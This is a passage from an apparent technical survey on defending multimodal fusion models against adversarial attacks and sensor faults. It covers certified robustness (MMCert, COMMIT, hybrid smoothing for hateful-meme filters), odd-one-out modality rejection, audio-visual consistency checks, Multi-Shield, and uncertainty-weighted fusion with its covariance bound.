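Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, extend the bound to late fusion with weights that add up to 1. Their method uses the stronger modality's predictions to train the weaker one on which answers to rule out, without pushing it towards the stronger modality's top answer. This enlarges the weaker modality's margin while preserving information that only it carries. They apply the method to both static and dynamic fusion, but the proof uses the same weights before and after the attack. If the weights depend on the input, an attacker may be able to change them, and the bound does not cover that.

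### Voting over random fragments

MMCert limits how *much* of each input an attacker can change, without limiting how far any part can move. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, divide each modality into basic elements, such as the pixels of an image or the individual values in a sound recording. The attacker may change up to r₁ elements of the first modality and r₂ of the second to anything at all, with full knowledge of the model. The defence works as follows:

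1. Choose k₁ elements at random from the first modality and k₂ from the second, and discard the rest.
2. Ask the model for an answer based on this fragment alone.
3. Repeat with many random fragments, and return the answer that gets the most votes.

The guarantee comes from the fragments that contain no altered element. The model gives the same answers on those as it would have given without an attack. If the modalities have n₁ and n₂ elements, the share of such fragments is

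q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. At worst, the attacker controls the vote of every other fragment, a share of 1 − q. The winner can lose that much and the runner-up can gain that much, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2(1 − q).

Wang and colleagues tested this on recognising a speaker's emotion from 108 video frames and 79,380 sound values. Each fragment kept only 5 frames and 1,000 sound values. If an attacker changes 8 of each, about 68% of fragments avoid the altered frames and 90% avoid the altered sound values, so the share that avoid both, q, is about 0.61. The winning answer therefore needs a lead of 78 percentage points. The correct answer had this lead in more than 40% of test clips. An older method that draws its fragments from one pool of frames and sound values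 certified no clips.

With 10 changes to each modality, the required lead is about 93 points. The evaluation used 100 fragments per clip, and after allowing for chance, even a unanimous vote establishes a share of only about 92%, so certified accuracy was zero. More fragments would tighten the estimate, but computation would rise in proportion, since each fragment needs its own run of the model.

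The certificate covers only small attacks. Eight frames are about a quarter of a second of video, and eight sound values last less than half a millisecond. The certificate gives no protection against a source that is false throughout, because every fragment includes part of it and q falls to zero. The same is true of faint noise across a whole image, even if no pixel changes by much. The model also has to recognise an emotion from 5 frames and about 1% of the sound, so Wang and colleagues had to train it on fragments.

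A defender who expects one modality to be easier to attack can take fewer elements from it and more from the other. In a road-finding test where the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, fragments with nine colour pixels for every depth pixel gave better guarantees than fragments with equal numbers of each. This works only if the smaller sample is still enough for accurate answers.

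### When the scene moves or both inputs matter

Other certificates cover changes that are poorly described by a count of altered pixels or a small overall distance. If the car in front turns, most of its pixels and laser returns change, although no sensor gives false data. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detectors against such movements. It divides the possible angles into small steps, adds random noise to both inputs at each step and takes the median output. It then bounds the output for every angle between steps, assuming that the input changes smoothly enough within each one.

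The test used 62 simulated scenes. A detection counted if the model's confidence was at least 0.8, and a location counted if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than half their combined volume. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the certificate held for every rotation up to the stated angle.

| Model | Input | Detection, 20° | Location, 20° | Detection, 30° | Location, 30° |
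|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 69.4 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only CLOCs had certificates for both detection and location at either angle, which is an advantage of fusion. But the LiDAR-only model had better certified location results up to 20°, and the two fused models differed as much from each other as from the single-sensor models. When the car in front could instead be anywhere from 10 to 15 m away, FocalsConv had no certificates, while the camera-only model had certified detection in 27.4% of scenes. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv may depend heavily on image features. The calculation for rotation used 600,000 noisy samples, so it is suited to testing before deployment rather than use while driving.

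Certifying a system that takes both text and images is also difficult because text changes in whole words, while an image can change by any amount. Separate certificates for text and images do not cover an attack that changes both. Suppose a safety filter classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the share classified as unsafe is 30 percentage points above the threshold for blocking. The worst allowed change to the image could lower that share by 20 points, and so could the worst allowed change to the text. Each certificate is valid, but an attacker who makes both changes might get the input through.

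Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the worst joint change directly. They tested a filter on memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. This information is purely synergistic, so there is no redundancy to use, and the guarantee depends entirely on limiting the size of the change. With up to three added tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image change of size 0.5, the filter's correct decision was certified for 38% of the memes. With five or more added tokens, almost no decisions could be certified.

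The filter blocked an input if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looked unsafe. Such a low threshold makes a block hard to reverse, but it also means the filter blocks inputs on very weak evidence. If the attacker could replace tokens as well as add them, the certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average, because changing one or two words is often enough to make a hateful meme harmless.

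Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert's random fragments on 100 of these memes and could certify none. With half of each input kept, the filter classified only 12% of fragments as unsafe on average, because fragments often lost the word or the part of the picture needed to recognise the meme as unsafe. One altered token would appear in half of the fragments, far too many for a 12% share to guarantee the result. MMCert needs evidence spread widely enough for different fragments to support the same answer, which is itself a form of redundancy.

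The joint certificate takes about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. Delattre and colleagues cut the joint certificate's time to 44 seconds with a version that guarantees less. The joint certificate covers a filter with two possible answers, whereas a chatbot produces a long reply one token at a time. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it remains difficult to certify such a system as a whole, from the fusion of its inputs to the instructions it follows.

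## Rejecting the modality that disagrees

In selective modality rejection, a system without a certificate learns how its modalities normally agree and leaves out whichever one disagrees. Yang and colleagues, whose attacks on three-modality models cut accuracy on the kitchen task to zero, built a defence of this kind and tested it on the same three tasks. They based it on odd-one-out learning, in which a network has to pick the item in a set that does not belong.

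### How the odd-one-out defence works

The defence starts from an ordinary multimodal model that works on clean data. Yang and colleagues freeze its feature extractors (the separate networks that process each modality) so that later training cannot change them. They then replace the fusion step with two new parts.

One part, the odd-one-out network, takes the features of all k modalities and outputs k + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being inconsistent with the others and one for nothing being wrong. The driving model has a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a stereo depth map (calculated from two camera views), so its network has four outputs.

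The other part is a set of k + 1 small fusion networks, or branches. Each of the first k branches leaves out a different modality, and the last uses them all. The model runs every branch and takes a weighted sum of the results:

z_out = o₁e₁(z) + o₂e₂(z) + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁(z)

Here z stands for the features of all the modalities, eᵢ(z) is the output of the branch that leaves out modality i, and oᵢ is the probability that modality i is the odd one out. The final term pairs the branch that uses all the modalities with the probability that none of them is the odd one out. The model's remaining layers turn z_out into an answer.

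The exclusion is soft. Every branch keeps some weight, so a corrupted modality's influence is reduced but not capped. Suppose an attacker has changed the camera image, and the odd-one-out network gives the camera a probability of 0.9. The branch without the camera gets 90% of the weight, and the other three branches, which all use the camera, share the remaining 10%. As a simplification, suppose each branch produces a margin for the right answer, +2 from the clean branch and −9 from each of the others. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 9 = +0.9, so the answer is right. If the attacker could push the other branches to −30 each, the sum would be −1.2 and the answer would be wrong.

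When features from different modalities are aligned in space or time, the network produces separate probabilities for each position, so it can discount the camera in one part of the scene and still use it elsewhere.

### Training on attacked inputs

The odd-one-out network learns by minimising this loss:

−E[ log o(z)ₖ₊₁ + Σᵢ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ ]

E is the average over training examples, zᵢ* denotes the features of modality i after an attack, and z₋ᵢ denotes the clean features of the other modalities. The first term rewards a high probability of "nothing wrong" on a clean example. The second rewards a high probability, on each attacked example, for the modality that was attacked. The training program creates the attacks, so it already has the labels and nobody has to label the data by hand.

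Each training step goes like this:

1. Take a clean example and extract its features. Record one loss for how far the odd-one-out network is from "nothing wrong", and another for how far the whole model is from the right answer.
2. For each modality in turn, compute an attack on that modality against the current defended model. Record the same two losses, with the attacked modality now as the correct output of the odd-one-out network.
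3. Adjust the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers to reduce the total loss.

Covering every modality in the loop matters because training against attacks on one channel can make a fusion model less robust to attacks on the others, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

The frozen extractors remain as fragile as before, so an attacker can still badly distort the camera's features. The defence relies entirely on the new layers to detect the distortion and discount it. In return, training can take much less compute. Only 6.8 million of the driving model's about 208 million parameters need training on attacked inputs. The saving is smaller in the kitchen model, where the fusion layers have 57.9 million parameters and the extractors have 30.8 million.

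### Results against an attacker who knows the defence

Yang and colleagues tested the defence with a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including the odd-one-out network. The attacker takes ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the defended model's loss, while keeping the total change within the limit ε. For text, the attacker again replaces one word per sentence. The attack is adaptive because the attacker computes it through the defence.

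The table compares the defence with a gated model, which multiplies each modality's features by a learned weight. Yang and colleagues also trained the gated model on attacked inputs. Scores are the percentage correct for kitchen actions and film reviews, and average precision for cars. The last column gives the odd-one-out network's accuracy; guessing would give 25%.

| Task | Attacked modality | Gated model | Odd-one-out model | Oracle | Correct detection, % |
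|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | None | 30.6 | 31.4 | – | 66.8 |
| | Video frames | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 73.4 |
| | Motion | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 88.6 |
| | Audio | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 84.7 |
| Cars | None | 89.4 | 90.6 | – | 96.2 |
| | Camera image | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| | LiDAR depth | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews | None | 78.8 | 82.0 | – | 94.8 |
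| | Audio | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 95.3 |
| | Video | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 91.2 |
| | Text | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 86.4 |

The defence comes within about 5 points of the oracle on cars, where ordinary fusion had fallen below 15. In the kitchen it reaches 16.8% to 22.1%, compared with 21.9% to 25.6% for the oracle. It beats the gated model in every row.

The gated model scores far better when the attacker doesn't know the defence. Under transfer attacks on the kitchen task, it scored 22.7% to 26.3%, compared with 24.5% to 27.1% for the odd-one-out model. Tested only with transfer attacks, the two defences would have looked almost equal.

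Replacing the odd-one-out network with a random one tested whether detection was responsible for the improvement. Kitchen accuracy went back to 0.0% under every attack, and the car scores fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. On these two tasks, then, the model has to identify which modality to leave out, and having branches that leave one out is not enough.

The results on film reviews are less clear. With the random network, the model still scored 74.5% when the attacker changed the audio, slightly more than with the real one. It scored 61.7% under the video attack and 63.0% under the text attack, well above the undefended model. Much of the protection on this task therefore seems to come from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs, and detection seems to add a few points for video and text.

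### Why detection works better on the road

The odd-one-out network classified 96.2% of clean driving inputs as clean, but only 66.8% of clean kitchen inputs. In the other third of the kitchen cases, it wrongly flagged a modality as attacked. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, and their tests of single-modality models support this.

On cars, the camera alone scores 92.9, the stereo depth map 88.3 and the LiDAR depth map 87.0, against 93.5 for all three together. Each modality carries nearly everything the task needs, so a false one stands out against the other two. The driving task therefore comes close to the condition for identifying one false source among three, that each is sufficient alone. (These are average scores, though, and the condition would have to hold for each input.)

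The modalities overlap less in kitchen action recognition. Video frames alone give 18.7% accuracy, motion 19.0% and audio 12.1%, compared with 30.2% for all three together. Video frames are best for identifying the object, and motion is best for identifying the movement. When someone silently picks up a spoon, the audio provides little evidence about whether the video is right, so even clean clips can look inconsistent.

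Detection got worse when Yang and colleagues gave the odd-one-out network single-modality predictions to compare instead of features. These predictions included class scores and the positions of the boxes drawn around cars. Correct detection of an attack on the kitchen motion data dropped from 88.6% to 41.3%, and the defended car scores dropped to between 77.6 and 83.1. A prediction discards most of the context, and the context apparently made the inconsistency visible.

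The defence also needs features from each modality that an attack on another modality has not yet affected. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave undefended models five frames of a video and attacked one of the frames. A model that combined the frames at the start scored 22.5%, while one that processed them separately and averaged the outputs scored 67.0%. They therefore built the defence for mid and late fusion.

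### Does it cost clean accuracy?

Yang and colleagues state that their defence does not degrade performance on clean data. On kitchen actions and film reviews, the defended models scored 1.2 and 2.2 points higher than ordinary concatenation, which supports this claim. On the driving data, however, the defended model scored lower than the best ordinary model, by 3.0 points on cars, 1.6 on pedestrians and 2.3 on cyclists.

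To re-examine the driving loss, they trained a defended and an ordinary model for equally long and tested both on three splits of the data. On cars, the defended model scored 91.3 (standard deviation 2.7) and the ordinary model 92.8 (standard deviation 1.3), while the defended model did slightly better on cyclists. The difference could be chance, as they argue, but three splits cannot rule out a real loss of a point or two. "No clear loss" would therefore be a fairer description than "no loss".

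A mistaken weighting does little harm when all the inputs are sound, which helps to explain why the kitchen model keeps its clean accuracy even though a third of its detections on clean clips are wrong. The random network, which puts random weights on the branches, still had a clean accuracy of 30.1%.

The usual alternative is adversarial training of the whole model, including the extractors. On film reviews, this scored slightly better than the odd-one-out defence under attack (69.9% to 74.4%), but much worse on clean inputs (61.2% against 82.0%). It is odd for a model to do better under attack than on clean inputs, so this comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how strongly a small change to each modality affects the model, and trains the model to reduce and balance those sensitivities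 without rejecting any modality.

### Faults that are not attacks

A broken sensor may need a different test from an attacked one. In *Detect, Reject, Correct*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) built a model for robots that work by sight and touch, where a broken sensor can still return values that look valid. The model learns to reconstruct each sensor's data and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of corruption. It then discards that sensor and compensates with information from the others. The model finds the fault by testing one modality on its own, and uses redundancy only for the repair. It could handle kinds of corruption absent from its training, but Lee and colleagues designed it for faults, and an attacker might find a false input that it reconstructs well.

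*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* matches tests to faults in more detail. A camera that has shifted out of position calls for a comparison with the other sensors, because its images look normal. Failing hardware calls for a health check on the sensor itself, and frozen or missing frames call for a timestamp check. Finding data is harder, because public driving datasets contain few labelled sensor faults apart from bad weather, whereas a training program can generate as many labelled attacks as needed. The paper offers 94 simulated faults as a substitute.

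### Matching the sound to the lips

Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, treat a conflict between sound and lip movements as a sign of an attack, without trying to identify which of the two is false. They expect the noise an attacker adds to weaken the normal match between the two.

The system measures the match between sound and video with SyncNet, an existing network that detects whether a soundtrack is out of sync with a video. SyncNet computes the distance between the features of a five-frame video window and those of the sound at every offset up to one second either way. In a genuine clip, one offset gives a much smaller distance than the rest. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest, so it is low when no offset stands out. The system raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

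Ma and colleagues attacked two speech recognisers, changing the sound and the picture together. They report detection as an AUC, which is the chance that a random genuine clip gets a higher score than a random attacked one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The word recogniser was 97.2% accurate on clean clips. A one-step attack with the most noise lowered this to 10.4% and was detected with an AUC of 0.99. An attack that took several smaller steps under the tightest noise limit did more damage, lowering accuracy to 0.07%, and was much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.77.

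In the whole-sentence tests, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 when an attack counted as successful if at least half the words were right. It rose to between 0.83 and 0.90 when the output had to match exactly, because the attacker had to add more noise. Exact-match attacks rarely worked under the tightest noise limits.

It is encouraging that the check works at all when both modalities are attacked. But the attacker computed the noise to fool the recogniser, without trying to keep the sound and the lips in step. An attacker who knew about SyncNet could include its score in the calculation, and Ma and colleagues did not test this.

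The same comparison can expose fake clips in which someone has replaced a speaker's words. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) compares the sounds with the mouth movements in fine detail, because good fakes are no longer visibly out of sync. Its method classified 95.8% of clips correctly on average across the test scenarios, but only 82.8% when the fakes came from a video generator absent from its training data. The tests did not cover compressed video or background noise, which are common in clips shared online.

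### Multi-Shield: rejecting the whole input

Some systems give no answer when their parts disagree. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Multi-Shield. It checks an image classifier against CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar features.

The classifier first picks an answer, such as "dog". CLIP then compares the same image with a short phrase for every possible answer, such as "Picture of a dog" or "Picture of a parrot". The rejection score is

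R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ)

where h measures the similarity between image x and a phrase, Pᵢ is the phrase for answer i, and j is the classifier's answer. If CLIP's best match is also "dog", R is zero and the system answers "dog". If the parrot phrase scores 0.31 and the dog phrase 0.22, R is 0.09. Any score above zero makes the system abstain.

The table shows results for five classifiers with and without Multi-Shield. An abstention counts as a success under attack, because the system has avoided a wrong answer, but as an error on clean images.

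| Images and classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with Multi-Shield | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with Multi-Shield | Adaptive attack, with Multi-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7 | 87.0 | 66.8 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 75.1 | 67.1 | 27.0 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Food-101, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 74.4 |
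| Food-101, vision transformer | 86.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 27.9 |

Multi-Shield is very effective against an attacker who knows only about the classifier. But for the three ordinary classifiers, it succeeds only by abstaining, so the attacker can still prevent a correct answer even though they can no longer cause a wrong one. That may be acceptable when sorting photographs but not when steering a car.

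An adaptive attacker searches for a change that makes the classifier and CLIP agree on a wrong answer, which removes most of Multi-Shield's benefit. Under this attack, Multi-Shield adds only 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet for the adversarially trained classifiers in the table, and it lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 8 points. It still did better than an older rejection method that compares features within a single classifier. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the older method's score fell from 96.1% to zero under an adaptive attack, while Multi-Shield's fell to about 20%.

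Multi-Shield has this weakness because it has only one input from the outside world. The phrases are a fixed list and carry no information about the scene, so both models depend on the same pixels and one altered image reaches both. CLIP is also easy to fool, and an attack on it alone reduced its accuracy to 0%. Multi-Shield therefore has much weaker redundancy than a system with a camera and a LiDAR, where an attacker has to interfere with two separate devices.

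How much protection remains may depend on how differently the two models fail. Villani and colleagues compared three ordinary classifiers on each of four datasets, and the vision transformer did worst under the adaptive attack every time. The CLIP image encoders they describe are also vision transformers. Similar models may share weaknesses, so that one change fools both, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

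Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, measure how well an image matches ten phrases about damage, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", instead of comparing answers. They use 200 clean images to establish what is normal. Across seven attacks, the average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.93 for three classifiers and 0.85 for a fourth. It was lower, between 0.63 and 0.86, for two attacks whose changes follow the edges in the picture and look less like noise.

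"An image with noise" was a useful phrase, but "A noisy image" was almost useless, so the method evidently relies more on quirks in CLIP's features than on what the phrases mean. Krakover and colleagues report no attack designed to avoid their detector. Researchers are also applying consistency checks inside large multimodal models, as in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026).

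### Attacks that the tests leave out

The odd-one-out defence cannot handle an attack on two of its three modalities. Each branch leaves out at most one, so every branch would contain at least one false input, and the network has no output for "two are wrong". If the two false inputs agreed with each other, the clean one would be the odd one out. A designer could add branches that leave out pairs, but the number grows quickly. With six modalities and up to two attacked, the model would need 22 branches (1 + 6 + 15). Yang and colleagues leave this to future work, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also attacks only one sensor at a time. But *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on a car's camera and LiDAR.

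A physical attack may corrupt two modalities at once. Yang and colleagues changed the inputs digitally, so they could alter the camera image and leave the stereo depth map untouched. On a real car, the stereo depth map also comes from camera images, so a poster or projected pattern designed to attack the camera input could distort both. The defence would then reject the LiDAR input because it disagreed with the other two. The driving data is highly redundant partly because the camera image and depth map share a source.

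The adaptive attack could also be stronger. It used only ten steps, and the defence had trained on attacks of the same general kind. An attacker could take hundreds of steps from many starting points, or add a separate goal of pushing the odd-one-out network's output towards "nothing wrong". The odd-one-out model's scores are not a reliable lower limit until someone has attacked it as thoroughly as Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defences they broke.

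An attacker may also compromise the sensor itself. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malicious software in a LiDAR unit, which can keep producing plausible readings while under the attacker's control. The paper recommends first protecting the sensor's software, with measures such as signed updates, and then checking while the car is running that the sensor still has the approved code. It recommends comparisons with other sensors only as a secondary safeguard.

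## Weighting each modality by its own uncertainty

Confidence-aware fusion estimates the model's uncertainty about each modality separately, instead of checking for disagreement between modalities as the odd-one-out defence does. It then gives the more uncertain modalities less weight for that input. This can work with only two modalities, where a disagreement would not reveal which one is wrong. It can also catch faults in complementary information, such as when glare makes the camera network's prediction of a traffic light's colour uncertain. But a corrupted input keeps its weight if the model's uncertainty about it stays low.

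The inverse-variance rule is the simplest way to weight modalities by their uncertainty, but it takes each sensor's variance from a specification. A neural network has to estimate its uncertainty from the input.

### Entropy, energy and feature variance

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, 0.88 and 0.12 give 0.53 bits, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits. Entropy is easy to compute, but Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that a network can be extremely confident about inputs that look nothing like its training data.

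Part of the problem is that probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, namely 0.88 and 0.12. But training tends to raise the logits on familiar inputs, so their overall size also carries information. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for answer i, log is the natural logarithm, and T is a constant, often 1. Higher energy means more uncertainty. With T = 1, the logits 10 and 8 have an energy of −10.13, and the logits 2 and 0 have one of −2.13.

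Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 on an image of the kind it was trained on and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten. The energies were much easier to tell apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones, while the equivalent energy threshold accepted 33%. On images of textures, however, the energy score had a lower AUC than confidence (0.85 against 0.89).

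The third measure, feature variance, comes from an earlier stage of the network. Instead of a single number for each feature, the network outputs a mean, which carries the content, and a variance, which represents how noisy that content is. A high average variance marks the modality as uncertain. Nobody can label the correct variance, so the network has to learn it indirectly.

A formula then converts each modality's uncertainty into a weight, and different formulas can give very different weights. *URMF* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with text and an image, makes each weight proportional to e^(1/v), where v is the modality's average variance. Variances of 0.5 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while variances of 0.1 and 0.2, which have the same ratio, give 0.99 and 0.01. The inverse-variance rule would give 0.67 and 0.33 in both cases.

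### Calibration

Fusion compares confidence across modalities, so a given confidence should correspond to the same accuracy in each. Suppose the camera network outputs 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, while the LiDAR network outputs 85% and is right 85% of the time. A rule based on these confidences will favour the camera, the less reliable of the two.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

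ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. If 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, and another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a small network with a 1990s design was well calibrated, while a much more accurate 110-layer network was overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose.

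A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 reduces a margin of 4 to 2 and a confidence of 98% to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and later inputs come from the same distribution. A temperature chosen on clear images may be wrong in fog, when the weights matter most.

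Good calibration is also not enough. A network that is right 80% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its weight would never change. Dynamic fusion needs uncertainty that rises on the particular inputs the network gets wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that detects drones with colour and infrared cameras. Its uncertainty about whether a drone was present had a low ECE of 0.057, but the failures in the test were errors of position, which a separate estimate of positional uncertainty detected better. Most frames contained a drone, and the paper cautions that a model that is confidently right most of the time will look well calibrated on such data.

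### The covariance theorem

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, work out when changing the weights from input to input should help. They consider late fusion with two possible answers. Each modality m has its own classifier fₘ, and the fused output is

f(x) = Σ wₘ(x) fₘ(xₘ)

Let ℓ be the logistic loss of the fused output, and ℓₘ the loss of modality m's classifier alone. The argument has three steps.

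1. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The loss of a weighted average is therefore no greater than the weighted average of the losses, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to 1: ℓ ≤ Σ wₘℓₘ.
2. The same inequality holds on average over all inputs: E[ℓ] ≤ Σ E[wₘℓₘ].
3. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance: E[wₘℓₘ] = E[wₘ] E[ℓₘ] + Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ).

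The covariance is negative if a modality's weight tends to be low when its loss is high. In static fusion the weights never change, so the covariance is zero. The bound is therefore lower for dynamic fusion than for static fusion if the dynamic weights have the same averages as the static weights and the covariances are negative.

The full theorem replaces each unobservable E[ℓₘ] with the training loss plus terms that are larger when the classifier is more flexible or has fewer training examples. These terms are the same for static and dynamic fusion if both use the same classifiers, so the comparison depends on the covariance.

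Suppose modality 1 is clean half the time, with a loss of 0.2, and corrupted half the time, with a loss of 2.0. Modality 2 always has a loss of 0.5. Modality 1's average loss is 1.1, so equal weights give a bound of

0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.80

Now give modality 1 a weight of 0.8 when it is clean and 0.2 when it is corrupted, with the rest going to modality 2:

- clean: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26
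- corrupted: 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80

The average is 0.53. Each modality's weight still averages 0.5, and the whole improvement comes from modality 1's covariance of −0.27.

If the network is overconfident on corrupted inputs, it may give a modality more weight when corrupted than when clean. For example, giving modality 1 a weight of 0.2 when clean and 0.8 when corrupted changes the covariance to +0.27 and raises the bound to 1.07, well above the 0.80 from ignoring uncertainty.

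### What the theorem leaves open

These figures are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on one method's error does not prove that its actual error is smaller. In this example, the actual losses fall in the same order as the bounds. Recovering the margins from the losses gives actual fused losses of about 0.72 with equal weights, 0.47 with the good weights and 1.02 with the swapped ones.

Even with the good weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the fused answer is narrowly wrong on corrupted inputs. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a margin of −1.85 and a loss of 0.5 to a margin of +0.43, so the fused margin is about −0.02. The fused answer would be correct only if modality 1's weight were below 0.19.

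The theorem also compares dynamic fusion only with static fusion that has the same average weights. A static system that ignored modality 1 would have a loss of 0.50, below the dynamic bound of 0.53. Switching perfectly between the two modalities would give a loss of 0.35, so good weights can help a lot, but mediocre ones may be no better than leaving out an unreliable sensor.

The result depends on the assumption that uncertainty rises with loss. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to hold for any particular network. The averages also cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A new kind of sensor fault, or an attacker who finds input changes that leave confidence high, could reverse the sign of the covariance.

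### Making uncertainty follow loss

Zhang and colleagues' method, quality-aware multimodal fusion, computes an energy score for each modality and sets the modality's weight to αu + β, where u is the uncertainty and α is negative. The rule does not make the weights add up to 1, although the convexity step requires this. They found that the energy score alone did not follow the loss closely enough, so they added a penalty during training.

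The penalty uses each example's loss averaged over the whole of training. A large network eventually fits nearly all its training data, so the final losses are close to zero and are a poor guide to which examples were difficult. The average still separates easy examples from difficult ones, because networks usually learn the easy ones first. For any pair of examples, the penalty is zero only if the one with the higher weight also has the lower average loss, by at least as much as the weights differ.

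Others have tried more direct routes:

- *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) trains each modality's uncertainty to equal its loss, then weights each modality by the inverse of its uncertainty.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) compares the examples in each training batch and ties the relative confidence of each one to its relative difficulty.
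- Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, predict the probability that each modality gives to the correct answer. This always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a loss has no upper limit and is harder to predict.

Cao and colleagues also extend the theorem to show that a modality's weight should fall as its own loss rises and increase as the other modalities' losses rise. Their weight combines a modality's predicted probability of being right with the other modalities' share of the total predicted loss. With two modalities, though, the last step of their formula keeps every weight between about 0.12 and 0.88, so a sensor that returns pure noise would still receive about 12% of the total weight.

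### Accuracy under noise

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the weights followed the losses on a collection of food photographs paired with recipe text. With no added noise, the strength of the correlation was 0.27 for the plain energy score, 0.40 for entropy and 0.50 for their method. With heavy noise, it was 0.51, 0.45 and 0.74. The penalty clearly helps, but even a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the losses unexplained. They report only mild correlations on NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D, two collections of indoor scenes that pair colour images with depth maps.

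To test accuracy, they corrupted half of the modalities, using random noise in images and blanks in text. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later reran the same method to compare it with their own in *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from both studies.

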